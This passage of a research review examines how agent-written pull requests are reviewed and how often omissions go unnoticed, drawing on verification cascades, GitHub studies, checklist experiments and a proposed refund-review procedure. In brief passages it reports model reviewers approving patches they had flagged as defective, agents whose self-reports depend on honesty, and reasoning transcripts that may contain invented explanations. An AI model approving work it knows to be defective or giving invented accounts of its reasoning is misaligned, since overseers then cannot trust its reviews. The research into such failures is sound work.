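A failing test in step 4 is stronger evidence than a passing one. If the shop requires partial refunds and a valid test of a 30-euro refund fails, the patch is defective. If the test passes, the patch may still lack a limit on the total or a branch for when the provider doesn't respond. In one Django task, the generated test covered only one of the behaviours that the official tests checked, so a defective patch passed it. A failing test can also mislead. In another task, the generated test required more than the problem report did, so the project's own correct solution failed it.

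Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82 percent were defective, and 30 percent of the patches that passed were acceptable. About 30 percent of all patches that changed code were acceptable, so passing was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable, while failing raised the chance of a defect from about 70 to 82 percent. The first four steps decided only 36 of 121 submissions, and about 15 of those had no code changes, so the 82 and 30 percent figures probably represent just 9 of 11 patches and 3 of 10.

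The whole cascade rejected 76 percent of the defective submissions and 66 percent of the good ones. Llama, which reviewed the 85 undecided cases, made 19 of the 21 rejections of good patches. A newer reviewer might do better at this step. In a small comparison, GPT-4.1, which could read files and run commands, was wrong in 36 percent of the cases it decided, against 46 percent for the cascade on the same set of tasks. However, GPT-4.1 left almost half of the cases undecided and ran less than one command per submission on average.

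### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Guo and colleagues used no human reviewers. Evidence about people comes mainly from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects:

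| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 percent | 35 percent |
| AI reviewers only | 41 percent | 35 percent |
| People and AI | 24 percent | 14 percent |
| People only | 6 percent | 17 percent |

Among pull requests that had any review, 8 percent of those by agents and 25 percent of those by people had only human reviewers. However, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of all pull requests in each group. Of the comments people wrote on agents' changes, 26 percent were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2 percent on changes by people.

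These records do not show how carefully anyone read the code. If a maintainer studied a change and approved it without commenting, Duma and colleagues would count that as no review. They would also count a comment that said only "looks good to me" as human review.

### How often reviewers name incomplete work

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, read 562 rejected agent pull requests and assigned each a main reason for rejection. They labelled 15 (3 percent) as incomplete and 19 as incorrect. Far more failed automated builds or tests (99), duplicated other work (142) or were closed without meaningful human response (228).

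Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, studied only bug fixes. Of 306 rejected fixes, they classified 2 as partial fixes that left out key functionality. Another 17 fell into a category covering both incorrect and incomplete changes, so the share rejected as incomplete was between about 1 and 6 percent. They found no clear reason for the rejection of 151 fixes, nearly half.

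Missing explanations for rejections are a problem throughout this research. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 68 percent of the rejected pull requests had no clear feedback on why they were rejected. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found an observable technical failure in 36 percent of 353 rejections and no identifiable reason in another 33 percent.

These shares are much lower than Guo and colleagues' 76 omissions in 154 submissions, partly because the studies count different things. If an agent leaves out a required branch and a test fails, Ehsani and colleagues may record a test failure, while Guo and colleagues record an omission. A duplicate pull request may also be incomplete, but it receives only one label. The rejection studies also exclude omissions in accepted pull requests, and in Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects had merged 71 percent of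 the agents' pull requests.

### What reviewers comment on and ask for

Comments on individual lines give a broader picture than reasons for rejection, but they rarely distinguish missing code from wrong code. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted about 19,000 review comments on agents' pull requests by theme. The largest theme, with 38.5 percent of comments, combined correctness, logic changes and feature development. It would probably include both a request to add a missing refund limit and a correction to a wrong amount. About 5 percent of comments concerned tests.

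Some comments identify something the agent failed to use. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 comments for the names of existing files, functions and other items outside the change under review. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", naming a function in a file the agent had not touched. Such references appeared in 6.5 percent of the comments. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only a little over 1 percent matched by chance.

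The true share is probably closer to 9 or 10 percent, because the search missed about 40 percent of the references in a validation sample. These references were more common in larger projects, but comments on people's pull requests followed a similar pattern, so the study gives little reason to think that agents overlook existing code more than people do as a project grows. A reference to existing code is also not always a report of an omission, because the reviewer may want the agent to replace duplicate code that already works.

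In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about what reviewers want to see before they approve a change. They asked each person the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and about those written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to reason through all critical cases is what most often makes a change ready to approve | 28 percent | 55 percent |
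| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often makes it ready | 41 percent | 24 percent |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19 percent | 44 percent |

For AI-written changes, more reviewers said they ran or inspected tests (65 percent, against 52 percent for human-written changes), but fewer accepted tests as sufficient. Their caution is sensible if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, since it may have left the same case out of both. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41 percent mentioned missing project context, such as undocumented business rules. Another 29 percent described code that looked right but contained hidden errors, including missed edge cases.

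In the same survey, reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 51 percent said they would put off or skip reviewing an AI-written pull request that changed behaviour without adding tests, and 65 percent would do so if the description was vague. Some asked for a test that failed before the change and passed afterwards. Guo and colleagues likewise used a generated test only if it failed on the original code.

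These survey answers are self-reported, and they describe more scrutiny than the GitHub records show. Both can be accurate, because people who volunteer for a survey about code review may be more careful than average, and some of their checking leaves no comment. Reviewers can reason only about the cases they think of, and the survey did not measure whether reasoning through critical cases helps them find more omissions.

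### Omissions that leave no comment

Like project defect records, review comments include only the omissions that somebody noticed. In the records of Llama's patch-only reviews, the nine omissions in the Django set appear only as approvals. A project with careless reviewers can therefore seem to have fewer omissions than one with careful reviewers, even if agents leave out just as much in both.

*VeeReview* (2026) avoids some of this dependence on reviewers. It classifies the evidence of testing and other verification in each pull request before anyone decides whether to merge it, and compares agents' changes with similar ones by people. This can reveal a missing test even if no reviewer mentioned it. It cannot reveal that the agent forgot a requirement, because the presence or absence of a test doesn't establish whether the code does everything the user asked for.

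Counting unnoticed omissions requires a reference independent of the review, such as hidden tests or a project's later corrections. Even these miss an omission that no test covers and no user has run into yet, as could happen with the refund limit.

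## Whether the reading techniques carry over to agent-written pull requests

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people review agent-written pull requests from assigned perspectives, with scenarios, or with a list of requirements to check off. Researchers have given such instructions to language models, and checklists to people reviewing human-written changes, but none of them reported how many omissions this helped reviewers find. The case for using the techniques on agent-written pull requests therefore depends mostly on whether a pull request still provides the conditions they were designed for.

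### The nearest direct tests

The closest experiment with people used human-written code. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had 67 professional developers review three changes to the text editor jEdit, shown as diffs. Some had no instructions, some had a checklist of 18 questions, and others had a guided checklist that showed the same questions one at a time for each class and method.

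| Average share of defects found | No instructions | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change (31 lines, 3 defects) | 7 percent | 14 percent | 20 percent |
| Large change A (490 lines, 9 defects) | 9 percent | 7 percent | 6 percent |
| Large change B (233 lines, 10 defects) | 1 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| All three changes | 7.0 percent | 9.7 percent | 7.3 percent |

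Neither checklist had a reliable overall advantage. About 72 percent of the developers did not regularly review code, and their scores were so low that a difference had little room to appear. The checklist had at least one question related to every defect, yet its readers found fewer than one in ten. A general question that covers a defect evidently helps much less than naming the missing item, which let every model reviewer in Guo and colleagues' controlled test catch every omission.

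The best test on agent-written patches used models throughout. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that directs a coding agent through several stages. In the audit stage, a model lists the requirements in the problem report, picks an input for each one, and traces what the patch would do with that input, without running the code. In the last stage, the model works out inputs and expected outputs before it writes any tests.

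On a sample of 100 tasks, the system solved 58 without the tracing in these two stages, 61 with tracing in the audit, and 68 when it also worked out the expected outputs. The difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance. All versions kept the list of requirements, so the comparison does not show what the list contributes.

One case does involve an omission. A patch met six of the eight requirements the model had listed and left one file untouched. The audit identified the two unmet requirements, and the agent then completed the patch. The audit also raised false alarms. Across 731 tasks and three models, it flagged 804 patches, and the repair stage dismissed 262 of those flags. The final patch passed the hidden tests in 126 of these cases, so many of the dismissals were probably right.

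*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) comes closest to perspective-based reading. On five internal documents and programs, one review session covered 57 percent of the defects, and a panel of three sessions with different personas covered 84 percent. But three independent sessions that each found 57 percent would together find 92 percent, whatever their personas, so the result is no evidence that the personas helped. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) compares systems that give each agent one aspect of quality to review with a single agent that receives all the instructions and, going by its title, concludes that one agent can be enough.

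Guo and colleagues did label omissions, but their requirement-by-requirement notes led models to reject good patches along with defective ones. Of 61 correct patches in a separate set, three reviewers with such notes accepted only 12, 5 and 7.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) plans an experiment that may give better evidence about human reviewers. Four groups of developers will review agents' changes with the diff alone, or with the diff plus the prompt, a short summary or the full session record. The researchers will measure defects found, false alarms, review time and whether the decisions were correct. None of the four groups will follow a reading procedure, but a fifth group that does could be added.

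### Which conditions survive

| What inspections assumed | What a pull request usually offers | Does the condition carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A reference document | A short request | Holds for what the request states; the rest needs someone who knows the domain |
| A reader who builds something from it | A reader who looks through a diff | Can be restored by writing tests |
| An author who can answer questions | A fluent summary | Mostly lost |
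| Several readers | One reviewer or none | Models can restore part of it |
| Hours of time | Often minutes | Lost for line-by-line reading; a short list of items may fit |

The Bosch developers had a specification to compare the code with, but the shop's reviewer has only one sentence. From it, the reviewer can tell that partial refunds are missing but can't detect the other two omissions. The reviewer is therefore inspecting the requirements as well as the code, and students in Brazil who inspected requirements found only 7 to 12 percent of the omissions.

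Building something is easier to restore, because the project needs tests anyway. An agent can write the test code, but the reviewer should still decide the expected results, because that is when a missing fact becomes noticeable. An agent testing an 81-euro refund on an 80-euro order may simply choose a result and carry on. Changing reviewers' habits may be harder, since the expert reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* chose what to read as they went along.

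Agents' summaries of their pull requests are usually accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's did. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) rated only 1.7 percent of agents' pull requests as highly inconsistent, and projects took 3.5 times as long to merge those. However, both studies compare the description with the diff. The summary "Adds refunds for paid orders and updates their status" would accurately describe the five lines of refund code but would not mention what is missing from them, which a reviewer could find only by comparing the code with the request.

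In a Fagan inspection, reviewers could question the designer and the coder, who were in the room. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes that a reviewer cannot question a model about its intent in the same way, and that a transcript of its reasoning may contain invented explanations. Reviewers also seem to ask less about agent-written code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31 percent of people's comments on human-written code were aimed at understanding the change, compared with 17 percent on agent-written code. It may still be worth asking the agent what it left out, because agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that Guo and colleagues had introduced. However, this depends on the agent's honesty, and an agent cannot report leaving out something it never considered, such as a refund limit.

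Inspections typically use several human readers, but the counts by Duma and colleagues imply that people took part in reviewing 16 percent of agents' pull requests in popular projects. Models can supply more readings. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that single model reviews were inconsistent and that merging several independent ones detected more real defects, though merging cannot recover an omission that every review misses. Having fewer human readers may also matter less than the original theory implied. At Lucent, two reviewers found more defects than one, but teams of four found no more than two reviewers did. At Lund, mixing perspectives made almost no difference.

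### What a full inspection would cost

Suppose an agent opens a pull request with 1,500 lines of code, not counting comments. At IBM's rates for systems programming, a team of four would need:

| Activity | Rate | Time | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 125 lines an hour | 12 hours each | 48 |
| Meeting | 150 lines an hour | 10 hours, or five two-hour sessions | 40 |
| Total | | | 88 |

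If the agent produced one such change every working day, inspecting its work would occupy eleven people full time. That excludes the author's corrections, which an agent could make.

A team could drop the meeting, which would leave 48 person-hours, or 12 with a single reader. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites Lawrence Votta's finding that inspectors identified most defects during individual preparation. If the team kept the meeting, the faster pace of Aetna's business programs would cut it to just under three hours. Splitting the change into smaller ones would not reduce the number of lines, and in the experiment reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, reviewers who received smaller, self-contained changes did not find more defects.

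In practice, people read faster. The developers in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment spent about 20 minutes on the 490-line change, for which IBM's preparation rate would allow nearly four hours. They found 8 percent of its defects, though their inexperience may explain much of that.

IBM's rates have a more basic flaw for finding omissions, because they depend on how much code is present. At those rates, a reader would have two and a half minutes to prepare for the five-line refund diff. If the agent had written the partial refunds, the limit and the error handling, the diff might have had 30 lines and the reader would have had 14 minutes, so the change with more missing gets less time. Planning the review by the number of things the code has to do would make more sense. With 20 items and five minutes for each, one person would need an hour and 40 minutes, though nobody has measured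 how long such checks take.

### A review procedure for the refund change

The following procedure keeps the parts of the reading techniques that suit one reviewer with limited time.

1. Before opening the diff, list what the request requires. For the shop: only support staff can make refunds, the order must be paid, and staff can refund it in full or in part.
2. Work out tests and their expected results. On an 80-euro order, refund 30 euros, then 50, then 1 more. The request gives no result for the last refund, so ask the shop, and add the answer to the list.
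3. List what can fail. The payment provider can accept the refund, refuse it or not answer. Add what the program should do in each case.
4. Open the diff and look for each item. Note the line that provides it. If there is none, search the rest of the program before reporting the item as missing.

| Expected item | Source | Where it is in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Only support staff can make refunds | Request | Not in the diff; check the code that calls `refund` |
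| The order must be paid | Request | Not in the diff; check `find_payment` |
| Staff can refund the full amount | Request | The line that calls `send_back` |
| Staff can refund part of the amount | Request | Missing: `refund` takes no amount |
| Refunds cannot exceed the payment | Third test, confirmed by the shop | Missing, unless the payment code has a limit |
| The program handles a refusal or no answer | List of failures | Missing: nothing uses the provider's reply |

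Step 4 has to extend beyond the diff because the checks in the first two rows may exist elsewhere. A reviewer who reported them as missing without looking could raise false alarms.

| Step | Closest evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the requirements | Practitioners who checked designs against the analysis found more defects; model judges of clinical notes did better with a separate verdict on each listed fact | Analogy only |
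| 2. Derive tests | DeskCheck solved 68 tasks instead of 61 | Tested with models on agents' patches; analogy for people |
| 3. List the failures | Badly handled errors led to 44 of 48 catastrophic failures in distributed systems | Analogy only; no test of this as a reading step |
| 4. Find each item | DeskCheck solved 61 tasks instead of 58; model reviewers caught every omission when told what was missing | Tested with models; analogy for people |

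The case for making the list before opening the diff also rests on analogy, mainly with the finding that people shown a shortened fault tree underestimated the causes it left out. Some agent developers already use this order. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells an agent to derive the correct result from the problem report before it rereads its own patch.

The reviewer can decide the expected results before opening the diff and let an agent write the test code afterwards. Guo and colleagues feared that a model that saw the patch would write tests that favoured it, but they found no such tests, and tests written without the patch were worse.

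Step 4 also needs a rule for handling missing items. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the request didn't require the behaviour. To prevent this, a missing item should block approval until the person who made the request says it is unnecessary. Without a list, reviewers may seldom raise such items. In the same study, missing functionality accounted for only 20 of the 293 findings in reviews that rejected a patch.

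A reviewer with time left could add stepwise abstraction, the technique Basili and Selby's code readers used. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) automates something similar. A model that has not seen the request infers from the patch what problem the patch solves, and the system compares that answer with the request.

### Whether people should inspect the code at all

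In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review. Developers in large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on reviews, and agents produce changes faster than people can read them. In his view, people approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval provides no real assurance. He would have independent agents review each change and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. To reduce missed defects, he proposes that several agents, perhaps built on different models, must all approve a change before it is merged.

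He also makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received, but nobody can tell in advance which changes those are. The refund request looks complete, so it would be treated as routine, and several agents could agree on code that sets no limit. His evidence of the agents' ability does not resolve this, because it comes largely from benchmarks whose problems have tests, and an unwritten requirement usually has none.

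Monperrus could reply that people reading a diff seldom think of the unwritten requirement either. The low detection rates and the many unreviewed pull requests support him. But they are evidence against the usual way of reading diffs, and they do not show that agents would notice the missing limit. Someone who knows the shop could find the omission in a few minutes, without reading any code, by working out what should happen after 80 euros.

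Kamalı and colleagues propose a five-stage workflow, from writing the pull request to looking back on the review, in which agents do much of the reviewing and people make the important decisions. However, help from a model may make people less careful. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspecting requirements were less accurate at detecting "smells" (signs of a poorly written requirement) with ChatGPT's support, and they saved no significant time. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but not a greater number of serious ones.

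One answer is to have people make their own list before they look at the model's findings. The novices' results fit this, since those who began with ChatGPT also learned less from the exercise. But the study examined smells, not omissions, and experienced reviewers may behave differently. It also did not establish that working alone first would prevent the loss of accuracy.

A third view is that the effort should go into specifications and executable checks, which a computer can apply to every later change. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a good test case, a payment system with cancellations and refunds. The researchers' formal model exposed several gaps, including partially approved payments that the code mishandled in some states. The repair eliminated all the original counterexamples. However, an early draft of it issued refunds automatically,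 until the system's owner supplied a business constraint that the formal methods could not have revealed.

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) proposes a remedy for patches that pass every check but still break an unwritten rule. When an expert rejects a plausible patch, the team records it as a counterexample, along with the rule it broke and the reason. If the rule is only discussed in conversation, the next agent can make the same mistake. For the shop, a bookkeeper would have to notice the missing limit once, and a test that tries to refund 81 euros of an 80-euro order would then catch it if it happened again.
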